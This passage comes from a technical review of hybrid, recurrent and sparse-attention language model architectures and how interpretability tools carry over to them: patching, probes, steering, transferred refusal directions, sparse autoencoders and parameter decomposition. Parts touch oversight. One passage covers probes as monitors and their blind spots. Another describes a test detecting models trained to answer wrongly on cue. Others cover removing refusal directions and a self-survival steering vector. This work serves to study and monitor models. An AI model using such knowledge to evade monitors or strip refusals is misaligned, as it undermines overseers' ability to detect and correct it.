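Testing whether this compensation is sufficient requires comparing models that differ only in their token mixers. The Kimi Team published such a comparison in its 2025 report on Kimi Linear, a forerunner of K3 with 20 KDA layers and 7 MLA layers. They trained this hybrid and a version with MLA in every layer on the same data with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on most tests, with short and long texts, and needed up to 75% less key-value cache. This is good evidence that a hybrid need not be weaker at that scale, which was 48 billion parameters with 3 billion active per token. But K3 has almost 60 times as many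 parameters in total. For K3 itself, Kimi reports only that all changes to architecture, training and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor K2. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

Comparisons between finished products are even harder to interpret. For example, Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5 processes 3.5 times as many tokens per second as Kimi K2 when the text is 32,000 tokens long. Raschka points out that this compares two complete systems with different numbers of active parameters, so it doesn't measure the benefit of Lightning Attention.

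### MiniMax's changes of course

The Chinese company MiniMax has released large models with three different attention designs in a year and a half. Its experience suggests that a matched comparison at moderate scale can miss important weaknesses.

According to 李, in late 2023 Zhong Yiran wanted a company to try linear attention at scale. Linear attention is a family of recurrent mixers made by removing the softmax from attention. Zhong had worked on it since 2021, and his largest model so far had 15 billion parameters. He thought success was almost certain, but guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put the odds at about one half. The attempt would take up more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

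A MiniMax model with about 15 billion parameters, using only linear attention, performed almost as well as a transformer. Larger versions had trouble finding specific details in long texts, so MiniMax put some full attention back. It ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before committing to a design with seven Lightning Attention layers for each softmax attention layer. MiniMax-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used this design, as did MiniMax-M1 in June.

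The team then found a second weakness, which the benchmarks used for MiniMax-01 had not revealed. The hybrid was clearly worse than full attention at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several intermediate results. After the team designed new tests and changed the training, hybrids again matched full attention in small experiments. But MiniMax could not tell what other weaknesses its tests missed, or whether they would appear only in larger models. For M2 it therefore returned to full attention in every layer, which took more compute but behaved more predictably. M2.5, in February 2026, still used plain grouped-query attention. The article *Qwen3.5* (2026) likewise gives reliability as the reason.

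This case is uncertain evidence against hybrids in general. 李 gives no scores for the multi-hop tests, so the size of the loss is unknown. MiniMax also used a simple recurrent mixer and had attention in only one layer of eight, whereas K3 has a more selective mixer and attention in about one layer of four. Either difference might prevent the problem in K3. The case is stronger evidence that testing can miss weaknesses, since MiniMax had run thousands of experiments and still discovered this one only after building the large model.

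M3 abandoned full attention again in June 2026, because agents had made long histories so expensive. This time MiniMax chose sparse attention. Of M3's 60 layers, 3 use full attention and 57 use MiniMax Sparse Attention, which Lai and colleagues describe. Each sparse layer works in two steps:

1. A small extra component, the indexer, scores all earlier tokens against the current one. It groups them into blocks of 128 and gives each block the score of its best token.
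2. The layer selects 16 blocks, always including the current one, and computes ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in them. Each token therefore attends to at most 2,048 others.

Write N for the length of the text, H for the number of query heads, d for their length, G for the number of groups of heads that share keys and values, and e for the length of the indexer's vectors. The amount of computation is then

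full attention: 2HdN²

sparse attention: GeN² + 4HdN × 2,048

In the test model H is 64, G is 4 and d is 128. If e is also 128, the formulas reproduce the published result that sparse attention needs 28.4 times less computation at about a million tokens. They also imply that the indexer accounts for 89% of the remaining computation at that length, because it still compares all pairs of tokens. The saving therefore can't exceed a factor of 32 however long the text gets. The measured speedups were smaller, 14.2 times for reading a million-token text and 7.6 times for generating from it, because selecting and collecting the blocks takes time.

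Lai and colleagues compared full and sparse attention in models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One of the sparse models used sparse attention almost from the start. Another switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
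| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Retrieval, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The differences are small, and neither model scores higher on every test. After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 with full attention. It scored 2.1 points lower on tasks that involve ranking or using retrieved documents, and Lai and colleagues say that some gap in long-text retrieval remains. This matched comparison is larger than the one for Kimi Linear, but MiniMax's earlier hybrid had also passed the tests available at the time, so the same caution applies to M3.

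Conversion could make sparse attention spread quickly, because developers don't have to train a new model from scratch. It would also let interpretability researchers check directly whether a probe or a set of attention heads still works once attention becomes sparse, because the converted model starts from the original's weights.

### Sparse attention inside hybrids

MiniMax's kind of sparse attention saves computation but not memory. The layer has to keep every token's key and value, because a later token might select them. Recurrent layers save both, but they retrieve details poorly. Some developers now combine the two, using sparse attention in the few layers that would otherwise have full attention.

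The best-known form of sparse attention comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used it in DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. Its indexer selects individual tokens instead of blocks, and all heads in a layer share the selection. Z.ai adopted the method for GLM-5 in February 2026. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 34 layers of Kimi's KDA and 11 layers of DeepSeek-style sparse attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also from August, keeps Qwen's pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer but makes the attention sparse. MiniCPM-SALA had already combined Lightning Attention with sparse attention in February.

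The largest hybrids still include full attention, including K3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, which came out in the same month as Flash-Next. Z.ai's larger GLM-5.3 uses sparse attention throughout and no recurrence. The two August models that combine recurrence with sparse attention are both smaller, cheaper versions, so it is too early to say whether the combination will become standard.

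These designs add a selection step that older attention tools don't account for. A sparse layer still has an attention pattern, but the indexer excludes most tokens before the layer computes it. A weight of zero may mean that the token was irrelevant to the head or that the indexer had excluded it. The selection also has no usable gradient, which is why Lai and colleagues had to train the indexer with a separate objective. Attribution patching estimates effects from gradients, so it would miss any effect that a change has by altering which tokens the layer selects. Ordinary activation patching would include these effects, as long as the researcher reruns the indexer.

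Some models also reuse an earlier layer's computations in later layers. Tan and colleagues count five releases from 2026 in which later layers reuse an earlier layer's selections. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses keys and values as well. These pass directly from one layer to another without going through the residual stream, so replacing the stream between the two layers no longer replaces everything the later layer uses. Attention Residuals cause a similar problem for patching, but for a different reason.

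### What closed models use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models. In its announcement of K3, Kimi says the model is behind two of them overall, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The best models may therefore still use full attention everywhere, or they may have changed before the open ones did.

Two of these companies have released weights for smaller models. Google's Gemma 4 has one full-attention layer for every four or five windowed ones, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, from 2025, also mixes full and windowed attention. Neither has recurrent layers. This is weak evidence about the companies' best models, which are built on different budgets and may have to handle much longer texts. All developers face the same economic pressure, but a company that charges high prices can keep using expensive attention for longer. Some closed models also reportedly loop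 their layers, which would be a separate change from replacing full attention.

Researchers outside these companies can't apply tools that need activations or weights to closed models, so their tools only have to fit open models. The uncertainty therefore matters less for their choice of tools than for the value of their findings. If a finding depends on attention heads, nobody outside the companies can say whether it could hold in the models that most people use.

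### Four possible outcomes

The question of whether attention will survive combines several outcomes with different consequences for interpretability tools.

| Outcome | Examples from 2026 | Where attention patterns exist |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention stays | K2-Horizon, Mistral Medium 3.5 | In every layer |
| Attention becomes sparse | GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 | In every layer, after a selection step |
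| Hybrids prevail | Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Ling 2.5 | In about one token mixer in four to one in eight |
| Attention disappears | None of the leading open models | Nowhere |

The first three already exist side by side, and GLM-5.3-Flash belongs to both the second and the third. Developers also switch designs quickly. MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention in 17 months. A tool that suits only one of these designs could be out of date before it is finished and could become useful again a year later.

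Of the three options, standard attention in every layer looks least likely to last, because its compute and memory use grow with the length of the history, and agents produce long histories. It is still the safest choice for a developer who fears hidden weaknesses in the alternatives, and a way to store keys and values in less memory would keep it in use longer. Sparse attention and hybrids both have strong economic support, and current evidence does not clearly favour either, partly because developers can combine them. All three options concern only the token mixer. A model could keep standard attention and still change its residual stream, as K3 did, or loop its layers.

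The idea that attention will disappear has the least support. MiniMax tried a purely linear model and abandoned it when larger versions failed at retrieval. All eleven models in Tan and colleagues' comparison can still look up individual tokens. The 102 models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* include the purely recurrent xLSTM, but it has only 7 billion parameters. Researchers are trying to improve retrieval in linear and recurrent models, for example with larger states or separate states for different stretches of text. If one of these designs matched attention at exact recall in a large model, the main reason for keeping attention layers would be gone.

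## Patching, probes and sparse dictionaries outside the transformer

In a hybrid such as Kimi K3, about three quarters of the token mixers have no attention pattern to examine. Activation patching, linear probes and sparse dictionaries don't need one. But a recurrent layer also has a state, so a researcher who treats the layer like attention may look for information in the wrong place.

### Activation patching

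Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal values an answer depends on. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used it to ask where a recurrent model recalls facts. The procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt correctly, such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the researcher saves its activations.
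2. In the corrupted run, the subject is Pelé instead, so the model gives a different answer.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again. The researcher replaces one activation with the saved one and lets the model compute the rest.

The effect of the patch is the share of the original answer that it restores:

effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Here p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

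The formula is the same for every architecture, but recurrence changes what a patch at one token can reach. Take the delta-rule example from earlier, in which a layer stored the values 10, 20 and 30 under three keys. Suppose these are the values in the clean run, and the first value is 50 in the corrupted run. The fourth and fifth tokens write nothing and query the state with k₁. Both get 14.8 in the clean run and 40.4 in the corrupted run. At the fourth token, a researcher could patch any of three things:

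| Patched at token 4 | Answer at token 4 | Answer at token 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| The stream entering the layer | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| The layer's output | 14.8 | 40.4 |
| The recurrent state | 14.8 | 14.8 |

Patching the stream does nothing because the two runs have the same fourth token, and the wrong value is already in the state. Patching the output corrects one answer but leaves the state wrong. Only patching the state corrects both answers.

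In an attention layer, the researcher could get the same result by replacing only the first token's stored value, but a recurrent layer has no separate entry for that token. Replacing the recurrent state replaces everything the layer stores, so a large effect shows that the state matters but not which part of it. To isolate one token, the researcher has to patch the layer's input at that token and recompute everything after it. Even then, the effect spreads to other keys. In the example, changing only the first value also moves the answer to k₂ from 26.4 to 7.2, because the third write depends on the value read from the state before it.

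### Facts and names in Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and Pythia, a transformer of the same size. Across 400 facts, patching Mamba's residual stream restored the answer mainly at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in later layers. This matches *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which traced recall in transformers to MLPs in the middle layers as the model processes the subject.

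Mamba matched the transformer less closely inside its layers. A Mamba layer multiplies two signals. One comes from a short convolution, which mixes each token with the ones just before it, followed by the recurrence. The other is a gate that depends only on the current token. An output matrix then maps the product into the residual stream. The recurrent part had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. Transformer MLPs are important only at the early site, but no part of the Mamba layer showed that pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

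This made it harder to decide where to edit a fact. Rank-one model editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. It adds a matrix Δ so that the subject's key k* returns a new value v*:

(W + Δ) k* ≈ v*

For a key of length one, the simplest solution is Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ. The delta rule makes the same correction to a recurrent state when β is 1 and the state does not decay, but ROME also adjusts the update to protect other keys. In transformers, researchers apply ROME to an MLP matrix. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing three other matrices in every layer. They made 2,000 edits, such as making Emmanuel Macron the president of England, and checked whether each edit worked, still worked when the prompt was rephrased, and left related facts unchanged.

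ROME made good edits in all three matrices over a range of early and middle layers. The output matrix worked best, although the analogy with transformers had suggested the gate's matrix, whose output doesn't pass through the recurrence in its own layer. Edits to the gate's matrix sometimes failed abruptly in the middle layers. ROME therefore worked outside the transformer, but knowing where to apply it in a transformer wasn't enough to identify the best matrix here.

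They also tested whether a linear function can replace the computation that maps a subject to a related fact, such as a person to their sport. They estimated the function from gradients on five examples per relation. The function gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. The method needs only gradients and vectors, so the similarity between the two models is reassuring but unsurprising.

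Attention knock-out was the only tool that clearly lost precision. It blocks the path from one token to another by removing a single attention weight. Mamba has no such weight, and a nonlinear step after the convolution makes it hard to subtract one token's contribution later. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced what a token feeds into the convolution and recurrence with an average value, which hides the token from all later tokens at once. Hiding the tokens that express the relation in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50%. Hiding the subject had a strong effect in the earliest layers and in layers 43 to 48. The order of events resembled that in transformers, but the test could not show which later token had used the information.

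Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a different task in Mamba, indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should answer "Anna". They found that layer 39 was a bottleneck for the task and that its recurrent state stored the names linearly. The layer's convolution also shifted each name one position forward, so the layer handled "Anna" at the token after "Anna". A researcher who patched only the name's own position after the convolution would miss the shifted name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso were still able to adapt an automated circuit-finding method based on attribution patching after accounting for such details.

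Together these studies are good evidence that patching works in a recurrent model, and that interpreting the results requires learning the architecture first. They are weaker evidence about today's hybrids, where information can reach a later token through the recurrent state or through an attention layer. Patching one route may have little effect because the other still carries the information.

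### Probes and steering

A logistic probe learns its direction by fitting labelled examples. An even simpler method subtracts the average vector of one class from that of the other:

δ = mean(h | class A) − mean(h | class B)

The researcher can classify a new vector by its dot product with δ, or steer the model by adding a multiple of δ to the stream. To remove the property, the researcher rescales δ to a unit vector r and replaces h with h − (h·r)r. The best directions for probing and steering can differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found that the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were.

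All of this works on the stream of a recurrent model without modification. Probing the recurrent state is harder. One KDA layer in K3 has a state of about 1.6 million numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand texts, so the researcher has to constrain the probe heavily or compress the state first. The layer's output is much smaller, but it contains only what the current query retrieves. A probe on the output or the stream could therefore miss a fact in the state that the model will retrieve a hundred tokens later. This is a drawback when using probes as monitors, though attention layers have a similar one because a probe on the current token doesn't cover the keys and values stored for earlier tokens.

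Paulo and colleagues tested steering on two recurrent architectures in 2024. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text collection, and compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2. They used multiple-choice questions with the desired and the opposite answer filled in to compute steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and a preference for the model's own survival. They expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all information about earlier text has to pass through a compressed state.

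Steering had somewhat smaller effects in the recurrent models. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer BTLM, and for several behaviours it did almost nothing in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2, but more consistently. These differences are small and each comes from a single pair of models, so they don't show that recurrence makes steering harder.

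Paulo and colleagues also applied the difference of means to the recurrent state, which gave them a steering method that transformers lack. Steering the state alone worked, and combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly, probably because a change to the residual stream already alters the state. For free text, they added the vector to RWKV's state once, before the model's reply, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every token. A vector for "use French" produced a story in French. How long such a change lasts depends on the layer's fading factor. At α = 0.99, 37% of it would remain after 100 tokens, and delta-rule writes could remove more.

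As in transformers, the tuned lens beat the logit lens, which lacks the tuned lens's learned correction, at every depth in Mamba and RWKV. But in Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly showed the input tokens. The Mamba models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so a vector that has barely changed since the embedding decodes to the token it came from. Transformers can also use one matrix for both, so recurrence isn't the cause.

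Their probing test is the most relevant to safety. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard Bob questions, despite the models' wrong outputs. The table gives the average AUROC over eleven tasks. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

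| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

(For contrast pairs, the paper's summary gives BTLM 0.52, but its results for the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

On average, the probes did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer. Their scores in this test varied far more by task than by architecture. On both models, they scored above 0.9 on sentiment and about 0.5 on two arithmetic tasks. A detector built from the same probes to flag unusual internal activity scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

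### Carrying a tool to another model

Paulo and colleagues transferred methods but retrained every probe and vector. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trained artefacts themselves can be transferred from one model to another. They used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered source-target pairs.

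For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's stream to the target's. Let X and Y hold the centred vectors of the two models, one row per prompt. The map is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ keeps the weights small. This requires no labels. To carry a direction, they passed the source vectors that defined it through the map and computed the difference of means again from the results. They then compared its effect with that of the target's own direction:

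recovery = (carried effect − baseline) / (own effect − baseline)

At one steering strength, for example, the models refused on average 2% of harmless requests without steering, 66% with their own refusal direction and 45% with a carried one. By these averages, the carried direction recovered 43 of the 64 percentage points that the models' own direction added, or 67%.

The three tools tested were a refusal direction, a correctness direction and a sentiment probe for film reviews. The refusal direction separates harmful from harmless instructions, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. The correctness direction picks the right answer in two multiple-choice tests, ARC and TruthfulQA. The general maps used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other maps also used unlabelled prompts of the kind each tool works on, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal.

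| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, added | Refusal, removed | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 71% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General plus task prompts | 102% | 82% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 78% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | 4% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Random source direction, general map | 0% | 2% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

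(The first four columns show recovery. The target's own sentiment probe scored 89.5%.)

Refusal steering kept about half its effect with general prompts and an average of 102% with task prompts. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless task prompts were enough to reach that average. The random directions did almost nothing, so the transferred direction must contain specific information about refusal. Model size mattered little, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 101% as strong in a 70-billion-parameter one as the larger model's own direction. The refusal figures cover 100 model pairs, because Mistral-7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target.

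Removing refusal was harder, with 82% recovery. That test subtracts the same direction at every layer, although the researchers estimated the direction at only one layer. When they fitted a separate map for each layer, recovery reached 101% of what the target's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the effect of task prompts with a measure they call coverage. If δ is the source's direction, then

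coverage = ‖δ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX‖ / ‖δ‖

The matrix shrinks each component of δ, and shrinks it more where the prompts vary less. It keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the component along an axis, where s² is the prompts' total squared variation along that axis. Suppose δ = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. If the prompts have s² = 99 on the first axis and 0 on the second, the first component becomes 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 and the second becomes 0, so coverage is 0.59. Adding a few task prompts with s² = 9 on the second axis raises the second component to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and coverage to 0.93.

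They prove that if the two models' vectors are related linearly on the relevant prompts, apart from random noise, the expected error of a carried tool comes entirely from this shrinkage. The data fit well. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those below 0.8 averaged only 4%. But coverage doesn't predict which pairs of models work best with a given set of prompts, because that depends on how the two models relate.

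These results explain some failures in earlier work. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred steering vectors for languages from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 2-billion-parameter one. The small model's own vectors worked 31% of the time for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, but the transferred ones worked only 1% and 2% of the time. Languages that were more frequent in a sample of web text transferred better, as one would expect if the map had been fitted on too little text in the rarer ones. Coverage may not explain every failure. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study by Syed (2026) in which mapped directions changed behaviour about as much as random ones.

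All 11 models (from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral families) use attention in every layer, so the study shows that tools transfer between models but doesn't test transfer between architectures. The method needs only the residual stream, so it would run on a Mamba or hybrid model, but the linear relation might not hold there. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found that linear maps can match final-layer vectors between Mamba and four small transformers, but they didn't use the maps to transfer a tool. The best test would use two models that differ only in their token mixers, like the hybrid and the full-attention model that the Kimi Team trained for its Kimi Linear comparison. A map between residual streams also can't transfer a tool that reads or changes a recurrent state.

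Agarwal (2026) reports "cross-architecture" steering transfer over all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal found that transfer works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and degrades below that size. In Armstrong and colleagues' own study, the two smallest targets showed no such decline with task prompts. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives Agarwal's success rates as 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for the targets' own and 65.7% for a baseline, and notes that the carried directions' advantage is not statistically significant. With results this close and only five models, Agarwal's study provides little evidence of how much the carried directions contribute. Researchers also use "cross-architecture" for transformers from different developers, so the term in the study's title doesn't establish that any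 of the five models is not a transformer. Unless at least one of them is recurrent, the study has the same limitation as the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Interpretability tools don't always transfer between models without a map, even when the models share an architecture. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of the same base model trained to reason at length. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in the first did not transfer cleanly to the second. Further training alone can make an artefact unreliable, so researchers may need to retrain their tools even when the architecture stays the same.

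Carrying a refusal direction over to a target model saves almost no labelling. The target's own direction, built from the same 16 prompts per class, recovered 97%, and it only requires sorting those prompts into harmful and harmless. Carrying helps more when labels are scarce. A sentiment probe carried with 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews. With 200 labelled questions, however, a new correctness direction beat the carried one on ARC, at 109% to 88%. For probes, then, the labelled dataset is usually more valuable to keep than the probe itself, and researchers can reuse it on any architecture.

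### Sparse dictionaries

Probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without labels. It computes a list of feature strengths f from a vector h, and then the reconstruction ĥ from f:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises having many strong features at once. Each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary. Researchers label each direction by reading the texts on which its feature is strongest, and test it by removing that feature's contribution from h and checking how the output changes.

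Researchers have trained such dictionaries on Mamba's stream in the same way as on a transformer's. A dictionary for the recurrent state would be far larger. One head's state in K3 has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. A dictionary with eight times as many features as entries would need 131,072 directions of 16,384 numbers each, or about 2.1 billion numbers, and the layer has 96 heads. Because each token writes a product of a value and a key to the state, a smaller dictionary could restrict its directions to such products. Each direction would then take 128 + 128 = 256 numbers, 64 times fewer. Dictionaries are a general method, but this version would suit only one kind of layer.

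A trained dictionary may also be easier to move between models than it first appears. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares two copies of a model that differ only in their training seed. A dictionary from one copy reconstructs the other's activations worse than predicting their average would. But after a single rotation of the activations, fitted to align the two copies, the reconstruction scores on Pythia models reach 0.85 to 0.99. The two copies apparently learn similar features but arrange them along different axes. This is the easiest case, since both copies have the same architecture and width. Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether their maps can carry sparse features between less similar models.

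### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A tool that runs on every architecture is hardly worth building if it achieves little on any of them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes on the raw activations, especially on prompts unlike the training data. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One plausible reason for the result is that a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so its features lose information that a probe on the raw activations can use.

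This result lowers the value of dictionaries, but it isn't a reason to prefer transformer-specific tools, because the linear probe that did better is at least as general as a dictionary.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied later in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This is a reasonable defence, because a researcher who can already label harmful prompts doesn't need a method that works without labels. A dictionary trained jointly on two models can, for example, list candidate features that only one of them has, which would be useful after a change of architecture, when nobody yet knows what to probe for. But sparse autoencoders are harder to evaluate if their purpose is discovery, since there is no simple score for finding something unexpected.

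Discovered features also need causal tests. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, and found features that responded strongly to particular names in the indirect-object task. Removing one such feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name, which averaged 3.7 logits, by about 0.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), so the features that looked most meaningful were often not the ones that affected the output most.

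This test used one small model and a dictionary trained with few resources, so better dictionaries may do better. Munigety's comparison with patching is still informative because it tested both methods on the same task. Patching a single attention head restored the full preference for the right name (a recovery of 1.02), and 0.96 of it when the prompts were reworded. Under such changes, the dictionary features often still responded to their names but affected the answer considerably less. Patching gave the more robust result. It is a general method, but here it was applied to an attention head, which recurrent layers don't have.

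## Parameter decomposition

Munigety's patching worked well partly because earlier research had shown which attention heads to patch. Parameter decomposition doesn't need a starting list of units, because training determines how the weights are divided into components.

Parameter decomposition needs only weights, which every network has. One component can include weights from several heads, so the method allows for working parts that don't coincide with the network's neurons, heads or layers. The components must also add up to the network's actual weights. Sparse dictionaries, the main alternative, have no such constraint, and a larger dictionary often just divides the same features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

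### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for component vectors of the same length with three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
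- Simplicity: each component consists of matrices of low rank in few layers. (A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output.)

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across several layers. Those weights should form one component, and removing it should change the output only for texts that use that fact.

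For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the k components with the highest estimates as its weights. Training reduces the resulting error in the output, the gap between the original weights and the sum of all components, and a penalty that grows with the components' rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so neurons had to serve several functions. APD found a component for each function, even when the neurons were spread over two layers. In a simpler network, the components had the right directions, but their weights were up to 11% too small.

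APD was impractical for anything larger than toy networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on settings such as k, whose right values nobody knows in advance for a real model. Braun and colleagues said that low-rank components would need less memory and that larger toy networks had been less sensitive to the settings. They also argued that training a sparse dictionary for every layer, and then working out how the dictionaries connect, might take just as much compute.

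### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the setting k and most of the memory cost. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices u_c v_cᵀ, called subcomponents. Their number may exceed the rank of W, so the method can find more mechanisms than the layer has dimensions.
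2. For each input, predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. A very small network makes this prediction from v_c·a, where a is the vector that W multiplies.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and compute the mask m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up at any strength.
4. Run the network with W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ in place of W, and compare its output with the original output.

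Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance networks together to minimise

L = L_faithful + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ |g_c|ᵖ

L_faithful is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. L_all is the output error when every layer is masked. L_layer is the average output error when one layer is masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes importances towards zero. Without it, the importance networks could avoid all output error by assigning high importance to every subcomponent.

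### One matrix and two inputs

Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Input A, (1, 0), gives the output (2, 0), and input B, (0, 1), gives (1, 3). Splitting W by columns gives P₁, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and P₂, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Splitting it by rows instead gives Q₁, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and Q₂, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3).

| Subcomponent | Output for A | Output for B |
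|---|---|---|
| P₁ | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| P₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Q₁ | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Q₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

Both pairs sum to W, so they are equally faithful. But with the columns, each input needs only one subcomponent, while with the rows, A needs one and B needs two. The importance penalty therefore favours the columns.

Suppose the importance networks predict 1 for P₁ and 0 for P₂, and the random draw for P₂ is 0.3. On input A the output is still (2, 0), so the prediction is right. On input B the same prediction would give (0.3, 0.9) instead of (1, 3), and the error would raise the predicted importance of P₂.

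Using random strengths also exposes mistakes that deleting all unimportant subcomponents at once would miss. If P₂ is split into two parts that produce (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5) on input A, the parts cancel, so deleting both leaves the output correct. With random strengths of 0.3 and 0.8, the output becomes (1.75, −0.75) instead of (2, 0), so SPD can't treat them as unimportant.

The best decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, each would require both columns. The best decomposition would then be one matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and another with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which also sum to W. A researcher therefore needs a representative sample of text, as for a sparse dictionary.

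### Toy networks without a clear answer

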